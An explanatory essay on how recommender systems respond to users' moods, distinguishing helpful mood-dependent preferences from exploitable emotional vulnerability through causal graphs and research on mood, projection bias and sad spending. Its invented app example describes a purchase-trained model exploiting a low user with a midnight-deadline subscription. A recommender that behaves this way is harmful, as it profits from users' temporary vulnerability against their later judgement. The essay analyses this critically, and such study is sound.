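# Separating mood-dependent preferences from exploitable emotional vulnerability in recommendations

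## How mood reaches a recommendation

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a person sees from a catalogue too large to browse, such as songs, films, posts, products or advertisements. People want different things from it depending on their mood, meaning their emotional state over minutes to days, such as low, tense or cheerful. Someone may want quieter music after a bad day, and a tired person may prefer to rewatch a series. Mood-dependent preferences are wants that a person has in one mood and not in another, and a recommender that responds to them helps its user.

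The same low mood can also leave him emotionally vulnerable, that is, more easily led to choices he would otherwise reject. A recommender can learn to respond to this vulnerability too, without anyone intending it. Companies train recommenders on records of what people clicked, played and bought, and a purchase someone made because he was worn down looks like any other purchase in those records. Separating the two effects starts with understanding how recommendations are made and how mood can affect them.

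### What a recommender predicts

A typical recommender estimates how likely the user is to take some measurable action on each candidate item, turns the estimate into a score and shows the items that score highest. The action varies with the business. *ML-DCN* (2026), a paper on ad ranking at Pinterest, defines the click-through rate as the probability that a user clicks on an advertisement after seeing it. An advertiser who wants sales also needs the probability that a click leads to a purchase or some other "conversion". *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the standard practice of multiplying the two. If 2% of viewers click and 5% of those who click buy, the score is 0.1%, and scores of this kind rank the advertisements in the auction for the slot. Social feeds combine more predictions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, found that the feed code released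 by X, formerly Twitter, in January 2026 predicted fifteen kinds of action, including likes, replies, dwell time (how long someone stays on a post), blocks and reports, and combined them all into one weighted score.

Audio services measure listening. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) write that companies almost always train recommenders on short-term measures, because long-term outcomes are noisy and hard to attribute to any single recommendation. Their podcast system at Spotify also measures only listening, but it estimates how much a recommendation will help form a lasting habit. People often don't stay with the shows they are most likely to try. In one test, the system increased listening time from recommendations by 81% over sixty days.

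All these quantities record a choice but not the reason for it. This is an old problem in the field. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows from viewing logs alone, without ratings. Researchers call such logs implicit feedback and star ratings explicit feedback. With only logs of users' behavior, they wrote, "we can only guess their preferences and true motives". A buyer may have wanted a gift for someone else or disliked the product after buying it, and a viewer may be asleep while the television is on.

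Hu and colleagues' remedy was to treat each observation as evidence of varying strength. The confidence that a user likes a show is c = 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the user watched it through and α is a constant, for which 40 worked well. Watching 70% of a show once gives a confidence of 29, and watching all of it twice gives 81. They reasoned that a single event can have many causes, while a recurring one more probably reflects the user's opinion. This is sensible for one-off causes such as gifts and naps, but it helps less with moods, because moods recur. A person who turns to the same show on every bad evening produces the repetition that the formula counts as strong evidence of liking.

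Shen and colleagues split clicks by the part of the advertisement that the user tapped, and found that taps on the button leading to the advertiser's site ended in a conversion nearly four times as often as likes and comments did. They treat the kind of tap as a signal of intent. It is a good predictor of a sale, but even this finer detail doesn't show why the person is about to buy or whether they would buy on another day.

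Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe the general problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Platforms infer what users want from what they do, but people often make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want. In their model, a change in content that raises engagement can leave users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changed.

### Mood, emotion and depression

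Everyday speech doesn't clearly separate emotions, moods and attitudes. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) distinguishes them using a scheme from the psychologist Klaus Scherer. An emotion is a short, intense response to something in particular, such as anger at a message or fear at a noise. A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and doesn't need a particular object. A person can be gloomy or irritable all afternoon without being gloomy or irritable about anything. Attitudes, such as liking a band, are more stable than either. Irritation at a badly chosen song is therefore an emotion that may be gone by the next track, while the afternoon-long irritability that made the song grate is a mood.

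Clinical depression is a disorder. The usual diagnostic criteria require low mood or a loss of interest for most of the day, nearly every day, over at least two weeks, together with other symptoms such as disturbed sleep. It is easily confused with a passing mood because "depressed" is also an ordinary mood word, which Hasan and Bunescu list next to "gloomy" and "listless". A single bleak evening or cheerful hour doesn't show whether someone has the disorder. Software that compares a user's behaviour tonight with their usual behaviour may detect a change of mood, but it will miss a condition that has lasted long enough to become part of that baseline.

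### The causal vocabulary

A *causal graph* can show how mood reaches a recommendation. It is a diagram of assumptions about what influences what. Each node represents a quantity, each arrow represents a direct influence, and the arrows never form a loop. For example, rain → wet road → braking distance is a causal graph with three nodes.

A *directed path* is a route through the graph that follows the arrows, such as the one from rain to braking distance. A *mediator* is a node in the middle of such a path. Rain lengthens braking distance by making the road wet, so the wet road is the mediator. A set of nodes *blocks* a path if the path passes through at least one of them.

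A *structural equation* gives a node's value as a function of its direct causes, plus a noise term for everything the graph leaves out. For example, a car's braking distance at a given speed might be 40 metres, plus 25 metres if the road is wet, plus noise. The equation describes causation in one direction only. Wetting the road lengthens the braking distance, but lengthening the distance by wearing down the brakes does not wet the road.

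An *intervention* sets a variable directly, overriding its usual causes. It is written do(road = wet), and in the drawing it erases every arrow into the variable's node. A street-cleaning truck that hoses down a dry street performs this intervention. The water changes how cars brake, but it has not rained. A driver who only *sees* a wet road has good reason to think it has rained.

These definitions follow *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), which applied them to a question with a structure similar to the one about mood. The University of California at Berkeley once admitted a lower share of its female applicants than of its male applicants. But women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Gender could influence admission directly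 or through a mediator, choice of department, and whether the gap was discrimination depends on which of these paths produced it.

We cannot tell from data alone how mood reaches a recommendation, because different sets of structural equations can produce exactly the same statistics. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on those statistics can in general determine whether an objectionable path is present. Anyone who uses a causal graph therefore has to defend the assumptions behind it.

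### One app with two slots

Consider an app whose home screen has a music slot and a paid-offer slot. M is the user's mood. W is his current stated want, expressed through a request, a search or a chosen setting. X represents behavioural signals such as dwell time, late-night use or repeated opening of the app. R is the score the app computes for an item from W and X.

*Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) reports that listeners told the streaming company Deezer that its automatic playlist launched songs "at the wrong time". They said that people who liked calm music at work did not want it at a party on a Friday night, and that likes and skips were a clumsy way to redirect the playlist. So Deezer added a wheel with six settings (Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, You & Me). Music experts labelled thousands of songs, classifiers extended the labels to millions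 more, and the playlist now includes only songs that score above a threshold for the chosen setting. Deezer calls the settings moods, but listeners use them to say what they want to hear. A man in a low mood may well pick Motivation because he is about to go for a run. In *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (Zeng, 2025), users likewise enter a desired mood, as a point on two scales, pleasantness and energy.

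Behavioural signals of mood can be simple. Hasan and Bunescu describe a music recommender that represents the user's emotional state without asking him to describe how he feels. It uses four running averages: keystrokes, how long he holds each key, mouse clicks, and how long he holds the button.

In the example app, mood influences the stated want (M→W) and the signals (M→X). The stated want influences the signals as well (W→X), since someone who asks for calm music gets long, slow tracks and so stays on them longer. Both W and X feed the score. Three directed paths lead from mood to recommendation:

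- M→W→R: the user feels low, asks for something calm, and the app scores calm items higher because he asked.
- M→W→X→R: he feels low and asks for something calm, listens longer as a result, and the longer listening changes the score.
- M→X→R: he feels low, opens the app again and again after dark and lingers on its screens, and the app scores items differently because of these traces, whatever he asked for.

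No arrow runs directly from M to R because the app is mood-blind, meaning that it has no mood feature among its inputs. Mood still affects the score through three indirect paths. Affect-dependence is any way in which a recommendation would change if the user's mood changed, and this app has a lot of it.

The graph shows a single moment because the music may lift the mood over an evening, which would create a loop. It also leaves out shared causes of mood and behaviour. For example, a late shift can lower a man's mood and delay his first look at the app until midnight. Late use would then be evidence about his mood even without the arrow M→X.

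Suppose a man comes home after a quarrel at work, opens a music app and types "something calm". The app offers a slow piano album, which he listens to for forty minutes and which is what he wanted. He has also opened the app five times since dinner and browsed without aim. The company trained the model behind its offer slot on purchase records in which people who behave like this late at night buy more often. The model therefore predicts a higher chance of a sale, and the app shows him a year's subscription to a stress-relief course at a discount that ends at midnight. He dismissed the same offer twice at lunchtime last week. Tonight he pays with one tap, and in the morning he tries to cancel.

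The company's records now show a long listen and a sale. Both count as successes, so the next round of training will strengthen the patterns behind them. The evening is an invented example. A different man might have left identical records that night by buying the same course in the same mood, and been glad of it for months.

Recommendations within the same slot can also serve the user well or badly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a music platform that plays one track after another and gains from longer sessions, for instance through advertising, while the user wants calm music to work to. If other music keeps him listening longer, he has to engage with it less often to steer the platform away from it.

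Structural equations make the difference between the paths exact. Let M be 0 on an ordinary evening and 1 on a low one, let W measure how strongly the user asks for calm, and let X measure how far he lingers and returns. The coefficients are made up:

W = 0.5M + noise

X = 0.6M + 0.4W + noise

R (calm album, music slot) = 1.0W + 0.4X

R (course, offer slot) = 0.04W + 1.0X

With equations this simple, the influence along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. For the album, M→W→X→R contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. The contributions add up:

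| Path | Calm album | Course |
|---|---|---|
| M→W→R | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| M→W→X→R | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| M→X→R | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A low mood raises both scores by 0.82, but its effect on the album comes mostly through the request, while its effect on the course mostly bypasses the request. When we hold the request fixed with do(W = 1) and vary only the mood, the album's score changes by 0.24 and the course's by 0.60. An auditor who measured only how much each recommendation changes with mood would still find the two slots equally affect-dependent.

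Deciding which dependence on mood is acceptable requires a judgement about people and their interests that the coefficients cannot provide. A natural proposal is to accept any influence that passes through the stated want, W, although a person in a low mood can ask for something they would reject in any other mood. The proposal would make W what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable, one that mood influences in a way judged acceptable.

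The other question, a technical one, is whether a system can keep the acceptable dependence on mood and drop the rest. Mood was never an input, so it can't be removed from the inputs. Removing X would cut mood's influence on the course from 0.82 to 0.02, but the music slot would lose everything else in those signals, including which calm albums this man never finishes.

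## Evidence that mood changes what people want

In the example app's graph, the arrow M→W represents the assumption that a low mood changes what the man asks for. Mood might instead leave his wants unchanged and only affect how easily he gives in to a suggestion. The most direct test is to randomly assign people to different moods, let them choose entertainment freely while alone, and record what they pick. Nobody recommends anything, so there is no suggestion to give in to. Media psychologists have run experiments like this since the late 1970s, many of them to test one theory.

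### Relief, or a match for the mood

Dolf Zillmann's mood management theory holds that people choose entertainment to improve how they feel. *Mood Adjustment via Mass Communication* (Knobloch, 2003) quotes its three predictions. First, people who are unpleasantly bored will choose something lively, while those who are unpleasantly tense will choose something calm. Second, people will choose something more pleasant than their current mood. Third, when they feel bad, they will avoid anything that resembles the cause, so a man who has just quarrelled with his wife would skip a divorce drama. People don't need to be aware that they are choosing this way. Zillmann thought such preferences came from conditioning, in which a choice that once brought relief becomes more likely later.

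Zillmann, Hezel and Medoff (1980), in *The Effect of Affective States on Selective Exposure to Televised Entertainment Fare*, put people into a good, bad or neutral mood and then left them with a television in what seemed to be a waiting period. They could watch a situation comedy, a game show, an action drama or nothing. People in a bad mood spent significantly less time on the comedy than people in a neutral mood, and they kept avoiding it for the full ten minutes. In a follow-up, people whom the experimenters had provoked tended to avoid hostile comedy, while people who were only frustrated preferred it. Neither group avoided non-hostile comedy.

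Zillmann and colleagues considered this consistent with a search for quick relief. The third prediction can explain it, since a joke at someone's expense is a poor escape from an insult. But the theory could have explained gloomy people watching more comedy just as easily as it explains their watching less, so the result is little evidence of why they chose as they did. It is better evidence for the simpler claim that changing people's moods changes what they choose.

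In other experiments, people chose material that matched their mood. Knobloch describes one from 1996 in which Erber, Wegner and Therriault played people cheerful or depressing music, then asked them to rank news headlines by how much they wanted to read the stories. Those who expected no company afterwards leaned towards stories that matched their mood, while those who expected to do a task with a stranger leaned towards stories that contrasted with it, as though to steady themselves before the meeting. In an earlier study by O'Neal and Taylor, annoyed men preferred violent programmes only if they thought they could take out their anger on the person who had annoyed them. Otherwise, they chose something that would cheer them up.

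Knobloch argues that people adjust their mood to suit what they have to do next, and that feeling as good as possible is only one of their possible aims. For example, a student finishing a paper may put on classical music even though he much prefers heavy metal.

She tested this on 64 undergraduates. Each did a short memory-matching exercise on a computer, either as a game with cartoon characters and fanfares or as a "task" with grey symbols and monotonous sounds. They learned that a longer round of the same version was coming. During a seven-minute wait, they could play any of eight chart songs, four upbeat (including Blink-182 and 'N Sync) and four subdued (including ballads by Whitney Houston and Britney Spears). Software logged what they played minute by minute.

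Over the whole wait, the type of exercise made no significant difference to how much upbeat music the students played. The difference was significant in the first minute, when students coming from the task played upbeat songs for 43 seconds and those coming from the game for 27, but not over the first two minutes combined. The task group played upbeat songs for about two thirds of the first three minutes and about one third of the next three, which Knobloch interprets as relief followed by preparation. In the last minute, they played more upbeat songs again, which she had not predicted.

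Knobloch ran the first-minute comparison as a supplementary analysis after the main test of mood management had found nothing. The same exercise set both a student's mood and his expectation of what came next, so only the timing separates the two influences. But she reports that in an earlier experiment, which gave people more freedom to improve their mood, the differences between mood groups lasted the full seven minutes. If her account is right, knowing that someone feels low is not enough to know what he wants to hear, because the same student may want a loud song now and a quiet one four minutes later.

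People also differ in how they respond to the same mood. The two studies in *Facing Our Feelings* found that mood management theory predicted media choices best for people who tend to cope with stress by avoiding it. Knobloch-Westerwick (2006) tried to explain differences between men and women that Zillmann had called "bewildering". She argued that men and women adjust their moods differently because social norms about mood differ by gender.

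Studies of daily life also support the theory, with similar complications. *Savoring the present* describes research in which people in a bad mood were more likely to exercise, go outdoors or chat with a friend, and left useful but unpleasant activities for when they felt better. In *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life*, people reported trying to reduce bad feelings more often than trying to increase good ones, and they found reducing bad feelings harder. People with more depressive symptoms had these aims about as often as others but reported less success.

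The theory is widely accepted, but the evidence for it is less direct than the number of studies suggests. Many of the studies cited for it did not measure moods or content choices in the way the theory requires.

### Music by the hour and by purpose

Streaming records are much larger than any laboratory study, but they contain no measurement of mood. Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust (2021), in *Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference*, used a public Spotify dataset of more than two billion streams, collected over eight weeks. For each of the 168 hours of the week, they averaged audio features of the music people played, such as tempo, loudness and danceability, then used clustering to group the hours with the most similar music. This produced five blocks, which came in the same order every day and typically began at about 6 a.m., noon, 8 p.m., 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. On Friday and Saturday nights,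 the evening block, with its faster and more danceable music, lasted until 3 or 4 a.m.

The pattern is regular, but the differences are tiny. Average tempo in all five blocks was between 122.3 and 122.8 beats per minute, a range too small to hear. People play a wide variety of music at every hour, and the mix shifts only slightly.

The shift may also come from something other than mood. The hour affects how people feel, but also whether they are commuting, working, dancing or trying to sleep, and any of these can change the music they choose. Heggli and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.47) between how varied people's music was at a given hour and how varied Americans' activities were at that hour in a national time-use survey. The listeners may also differ from hour to hour, since people are awake at different times. Because the dataset has no information on individuals, Heggli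 and colleagues couldn't follow one person from morning to night, although they cite an earlier study of a million listeners in which the daily pattern held across age, sex and region. Some of the streams presumably came from playlists that Spotify suggested for that time of day.

Two follow-ups asked people directly. In the first, a neural network assigned each of 253 playlists made by 89 participants to a block of the day, and the participants agreed with 63% of its choices. Agreement ranged from 82% for the evening to 35% for the small hours. The participants saw the network's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. In the second, 176 people rated when they would like to hear particular songs, and their preferences mostly did not match the predicted times. They preferred the morning and small-hours songs at the predicted times, had no clear preference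 for the afternoon and evening ones, and wanted the night songs less at night than at other times.

Asking people what they play for a given purpose gives a clearer contrast. Duman, Neto and colleagues (2022), in *Music we move to*, collected 278 songs that "make you want to move" from 173 people. Tan, Mavrolampados and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxation music for stress alleviation*, asked 93 Finnish-speaking young adults for about twenty minutes each of music they would like to use for relaxation, which came to 598 different tracks. Both compared their lists with the same 3.7 million tracks from Spotify's catalogue, using Spotify's own scores from 0 to 1:

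| Average score | Relaxation | Catalogue | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Valence (how positive it sounds) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Acousticness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Speechiness (spoken words) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Instrumentalness | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The dance list differs from the catalogue by about half a standard deviation on the first three rows, and the relaxation list by about a third or less. The last two rows show that both lists contain less speech and fewer instrumentals than the catalogue, but it is hard to see why wanting to dance and wanting to relax would have the same effect. A likelier reason is that the catalogue counts every track once, however rarely anyone plays it, while both lists consist of songs that people liked enough to name. Comparing the two lists with each other avoids this problem. The gap in energy is then about one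 standard deviation, which is large, although different people supplied the lists.

What people find relaxing also varies widely. Tan and colleagues sorted their tracks into three clusters. Only 13% of the tracks were slow instrumental music, the kind that experts and commercial playlists label as relaxing. Another 33% were acoustic and fairly neutral, and 54% were loud, energetic and danceable. System of a Down's "Toxicity" was among the ten tracks closest to the centre of this largest cluster. An app that recommended slow piano at every sign of stress would have misjudged most of these choices.

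The choices varied with the listeners' mental health. Listeners who scored one standard deviation higher on a depression questionnaire had 2.25 times the odds of choosing a loud, energetic track over a mellow instrumental one (95% interval 1.25 to 4.03). Higher anxiety scores were associated with the opposite choice, by a factor of 1.80 (95% interval 1.01 to 3.23). The anxiety interval only just excludes no effect, which fits a p-value of about .05 better than the .006 reported in the paper.

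These comparisons are between people, so they don't show that the same person would choose differently on a worse day. The participants also made their lists at home, before a laboratory session designed to stress them, so the lists record what they expected to find relaxing. Tan and colleagues suggest that people intuitively pick music that suits their state, but they left it to later work to test whether the music relaxes anyone.

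### Adding mood to a recommender

None of this research used a recommender. Zeng built one to test whether asking people about their mood improves their recommendations. Participants logged in with their Spotify accounts, and the system looked up songs similar to their favourites. It then offered two unlabelled recommendations. One was a control that ignored mood. The other weighted each song by exp(−D/k), where D is the distance between the song and the user's chosen mood, both plotted on scales of pleasantness and energy. Songs close to the chosen mood were therefore the most likely to be recommended, and the constant k determined how quickly the odds fell with distance.

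Recommendations that used mood averaged 3.59 on a five-point scale, and the others averaged 2.67. The difference was largest for "relaxed", where the average was 5.00 with mood and 2.33 without, and it was zero for "distressed" and "stimulated". The 27 pairs of ratings were spread over nine moods, so the average for each mood is based on very few songs.

Zeng reports a p-value of 0.010, which is too low. The 54 ratings came from only six participants, and his test treats them all as independent, even though one enthusiastic or grumpy participant supplies several ratings that lean the same way. The test also ignores that the ratings came in pairs. If we count each participant once and ask only which system they preferred, even a unanimous result would give a two-sided p-value of 0.031. The experiment is a promising pilot, but the improvement could easily be very different in a larger group.

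It is also unclear which arrow of the graph the experiment tests. Zeng writes in his abstract that the system uses a "desired mood", but he groups the ratings in his results by "self-reported mood". If the participants entered desired moods, they were stating a want (W), like the listeners who use Deezer's wheel. Higher ratings would then show that people like getting what they ask for, not that a system should infer a want from the mood (M) of someone who hasn't asked for anything.

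### Comfort viewing

The evidence that tiredness or stress leads people to rewatch familiar series is thin, even though this seems an obvious case of a mood-dependent preference. Much of it comes from asking people why they rewatch. In the interview *What rewatching old shows teaches us about ourselves* (2023), the researcher Russell describes a study of 23 people she conducted with Sidney Levy. She had expected nostalgia to be the main reason, but it wasn't. People compared the shows to comfort food and knew they liked them, even if they no longer remembered exactly why. Castle (2019), in *Comfort TV*, studied families, first-year students and hospital patients, and also found people using television to feel better. Accounts like these explain what rewatching means to people, but they don't compare what the same person chooses when tired and when rested.

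Relief and matching, the two tendencies seen in the laboratory, apparently also appeared together when the COVID-19 pandemic upset many people at once. Eden, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Media for Coping During COVID-19 Social Distancing*, mention early evidence that viewers were turning to reassuring, familiar programmes and also to ones about pandemics.

Grady, Eden and Wolfers (2025), in *Examining Comfort Media*, came closer to a proper test. They asked people in four countries to recall a physically stressful event such as an illness, a socially stressful one such as a fight with a loved one, or an ordinary encounter. Participants then described the media they would turn to and how much comfort they expected from it. Grady (2022) registered what appears to be the plan for this study, in which people in the United States, Britain, Germany and South Korea would be randomly assigned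 one of the three kinds of memory.

The media people found comforting was familiar and positive in every group, including the one that had recalled nothing stressful. This counts against the idea that stress is what makes familiar programmes comforting. Stress may change how much people want comfort without changing what comforts them. However, recalling a fight is a much weaker experience than having one, so real stress might have produced a difference between the groups.

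Grady and colleagues also found that people associated content they had seen before with comfort but not with emotional improvement. A person who says "it made me feel better" might mean either, and a recommender could provide one without the other. In *Intellectual television harms relaxation games help us detach*, Grady and Ellithorpe (2025) divide the benefits further into relaxation, detachment from worries, and a sense of mastery and of control, and report that different media go with different benefits. The study relies on diaries that people filled in afterwards, so "harms" and "help" are stronger words than the method can support. People who are already too tense to relax may also choose different programmes.

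Listeners give a more positive account of music. *The Goals and Effects of Music Listening* collected reports of 1,502 listening situations over ten days and found that, on average, the effects people reported were about as strong as the effects they had wanted. But listeners reported both the goals and the effects themselves, and the averages could match even if many of them didn't get the effects they wanted.

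A viewer could truthfully say that he wanted to watch the old series and that it comforted him, even if his mood was no different by bedtime. He might also wish the next morning that he had phoned a friend instead.

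## Evidence that a low mood can be exploited

Wanting something different in a low mood is not harmful in itself. To show that low moods can be exploited, we need evidence that they lead people to make choices they would otherwise reject, and that a company or its software can detect when or to whom this happens. Some of the best evidence on the first point concerns hunger and the weather, which are easier to measure than mood.

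### How a passing state distorts choice

People often knowingly act against their own interests. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, attributes this to "visceral factors", which include hunger, pain, drug cravings, moods and emotions. Each feels good or bad in itself and also changes how attractive other things seem. Responding to them is usually sensible, as when a hungry person eats, but it can cause problems when they are intense. A slightly sleepy person goes home early and catches up on rest, while a sleepier one has to put his alarm clock across the room so that he can't switch it off from bed. At the extreme, the feeling leaves almost no room for a decision, and Loewenstein points out that no one decides to fall asleep at the wheel.

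As a visceral factor grows stronger, attention narrows to whatever would relieve it, and to getting that relief now. A hungry person will make a bad trade to eat today instead of tomorrow. But Loewenstein expects the same person to choose between money now and money later just as anyone else would, provided the money can't be spent on food. Loewenstein also observes that high-pressure sellers create urgency, presumably because they know these states fade. They warn that someone else will buy the car, or that the deal on the stereo is about to expire. The discount on the stress-relief course in the example app creates the same kind of urgency by ending at midnight.

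Loewenstein's examples come mostly from addiction, hunger and pain, and an ordinary low mood is much milder than a craving for cocaine. He thinks people handle mild states fairly well, so this part of his theory gives little reason to worry about most low moods.

His other main claim applies more easily to mild states. People underrate the visceral factors that they will feel in the future, and so they plan badly for them. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe a more general tendency, projection bias, in which people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. Let u(c, s) be how much a person enjoys an item c in state s. He is in state s′ now and will be in state s when he uses the item. In their model, he predicts that his enjoyment will be

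û(c, s) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

The constant α runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for someone who assumes he will always feel as he does now.

Suppose a year of the stress-relief course would be worth $20 to the man in the example, because most of his evenings are ordinary. If every evening were like tonight, it would be worth $100. With α = 0.5, he values it at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = $60. If it costs $50, he buys it and ends up $30 worse off. He would make the same mistake with any α above 0.375.

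The calm album doesn't carry this risk, because he listens to it tonight, in the mood in which he chose it, and doesn't have to predict his future taste. Projection bias matters most for purchases that outlast the mood, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn of misguided purchases of durable goods. This suggests a recommender should be more careful about mood when it offers a year's subscription than when it picks the next song.

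Hungry people mistakenly let their current hunger influence what they choose to eat later. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery in the late afternoon a week later. Of the workers who were probably hungry when they chose, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 42% of those who chose just after lunch. Both groups would receive their snacks at the same time of day, so their hunger when choosing should have made no difference.

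### Returned coats

If a company sells more winter coats on a cold day, its customers may not have made a mistake. The cold may have reminded them that they need a coat, or led them to overestimate how often they will wear one. Sales rise in both cases, but returns should differ. People who needed the coat will keep it, and might even return fewer coats than usual, since one cold day is often followed by another. People who overestimated will return some of the coats when the weather turns milder.

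Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied about two million orders for cold-weather items. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return was 3.95% higher. If the cold had only reminded people of a need, we would expect fewer returns. Using a model of the buyers, they estimated the degree of projection bias (α) at about one half, meaning that people's forecasts fell roughly midway between their tastes on the day and their later tastes.

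The effect on returns is small. If the 3.95% is a relative change, as the wording suggests, and customers normally return ten coats in a hundred, they would return about 10.4 after the colder day. But returns probably understate the number of mistakes, because sending a parcel back takes effort and people keep plenty of things they regret buying.

Returns are useful because they add a second judgement by the buyer in a different state, while a sale records only what he thought when he bought. If he keeps the coat after the cold has passed, that is some evidence of later endorsement, meaning his approval of a choice once the mood or other state in which he made it has gone. The man who tries to cancel his course in the morning does not give that approval. A live recommender would need to collect a signal of this kind to measure regret, but most training records stop at the sale.

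A buyer's later judgement can also be wrong. Someone who unpacks a coat on a mild afternoon may underrate it for the same reason that another buyer overrated it in the cold. A return shows that a person's judgement changed along with his state, but it doesn't show that the later judgement was better.

The weather influences other purchases too. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) reports that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drives depend heavily on the weather at the time, and that no rational explanation the researchers considered could fully account for this. An earlier version, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, used data on more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house sales, and found that a swimming pool added more to a house's value in summer. Its title named projection bias as the cause. The later paper presents projection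 bias and salience as two possible explanations. Salience could matter because sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to the folding roof.

Buchheim and Kolaska found a similar pattern in advance sales of tickets for an outdoor cinema. Sunshine on the day of purchase increased orders, and sales responded to it from hour to hour, even though the weather that day barely predicted the weather on the evening of the film. The sun may also have improved people's mood, which could account for some of the effect. These studies show that a temporary state can distort purchases on a large scale, but none of them measured how the buyers felt.

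### Sadness and spending

Experiments on sadness address the question more directly. In *Misery is not Miserly*, Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008) paid 33 people $10 each and randomly assigned them to watch either a scene from *The Champ* in which a boy's mentor dies or a short documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. The first group then wrote about how such a loss would affect them, and the second about their daily activities. Afterwards, everyone said whether they would buy an insulated water bottle at each price from $0 to $10, in steps of 50 cents. The experimenters drew one of these prices at random and carried out the choice made at that price, so people had no reason to hide what they were willing to pay.

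People who had watched a sad film would pay $2.11 on average for a water bottle, compared with $0.56 for people who had watched a neutral one. The sad film had nothing to do with water bottles, so the sadness should have been irrelevant to how much people would pay.

Cryder and colleagues also counted how often each person wrote "I", "me", "my" or "myself". Sadness raised the price among people who used these words often, but made no detectable difference among those who used them rarely. Cryder and colleagues propose that sadness combined with self-focus lowers people's self-worth, and that people then value possessions more because owning them would restore it. The experiment didn't measure lowered self-worth or a desire to raise it, and they acknowledge that people who think less of themselves may instead value everything else more by contrast.

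The size of the effect is hard to believe. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) found that sad people gave up about 30% more money for an item than neutral people did. In the 2008 experiment by Cryder and colleagues, sad people gave up almost four times as much as neutral people. The effect grew from 0.48 to 1.41 standard deviations. After excluding two people who had misunderstood the instructions, the 2008 experiment had only 14 people in one group and 17 in the other. If the true effect were the size found in 2004, an experiment this small would have had only about a one in four chance of reaching statistical significance, and any significant result would have overestimated the effect by at least half. The findings about self-focus rest on the same 31 people and are even less certain.

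The 2008 experiment reproduced the direction of the 2004 result, using a different measure of what people would pay. But Lerner was an author of both, so they support each other less strongly than results from separate research groups would.

The experiment shows that an irrelevant feeling can raise what people will pay, which a seller could exploit. It doesn't show that the buyers would later have rejected the purchase, because nobody asked whether they regretted it, and $2.11 may well have been a good deal for the bottle.

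Sadness also makes people less patient, and here the harm is easier to see. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, Lerner, Li and Weber used a film to make some people sad, left others in a neutral state, then had them choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money to avoid a three-month wait. If a neutral person would take $80 today in place of $100 in three months, a sad one would take between $53 and $70. Sadness from a film won't last three months, so it is a poor reason to accept less money.

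This result conflicts with part of Loewenstein's account. He expected hunger to make people impatient about food but not about money, whereas sadness made people impatient about money unrelated to what had saddened them. The third experiment agrees with him in another respect. Sadness made getting something immediately more appealing but didn't make people more impatient in general, and Loewenstein likewise thought that a hungry person might choose normally between food tomorrow and food the day after. If this is right, offers of something tonight would tempt a sad person most.

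### When shopping helps

Other researchers have found that people who shop because they feel low often benefit from it. *Retail Therapy* (Atalay and Meloy, 2011) found that people in a bad mood bought more unplanned treats for themselves. The treats had a lasting positive effect on their mood, and the buyers didn't report guilt or regret. People could also hold back when restraint would make them feel better, which suggests that they were buying deliberately rather than losing control. Many of these purchases would pass a test of whether the buyer later endorses them.

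Rick, Pereira and Burson (2014), in *The Benefits of Retail Therapy*, ran three experiments on why shopping might relieve sadness. Sad people often feel that circumstances control their lives, and choosing what to buy may restore some sense of control. Making shopping choices reduced lingering sadness, even when the choices were hypothetical. It didn't reduce anger, which people tend to blame on someone else. If choosing is what helps, a sad person could benefit from filling a basket without buying anything, so the relief doesn't justify charging him as much as he will pay.

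These findings don't contradict the water-bottle experiment. Someone can pay too much for something because he is sad and still feel better after buying it. Cryder and colleagues argue that the sad people in their experiment weren't spending more to repair their mood, because theories of mood repair don't predict that self-focus would matter. They also cite work by Garg and Lerner in which sad people kept spending more even after something had cheered them up. A report on the experiment in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2008) quoted the remark "People have no idea this is going on," which similarly contrasted the effect with retail therapy, in which people shop to cheer themselves up.

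This awareness matters for a recommender. Someone who searches for a small treat after a bad day has made a plan, and may know from experience that it works, while someone who hasn't noticed that sadness has raised the price he will accept has no reason to be on his guard. Both may buy the same candle at the same time of night. Atalay and Meloy studied treats that people chose for themselves, so their result doesn't show that people would be equally happy with a more expensive purchase that a seller had timed to their mood.

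### What platforms have done

Laboratory results don't show whether any company uses low moods in this way. The public record on social media contains internal research, accusations and denials, and is less conclusive than the headlines suggest.

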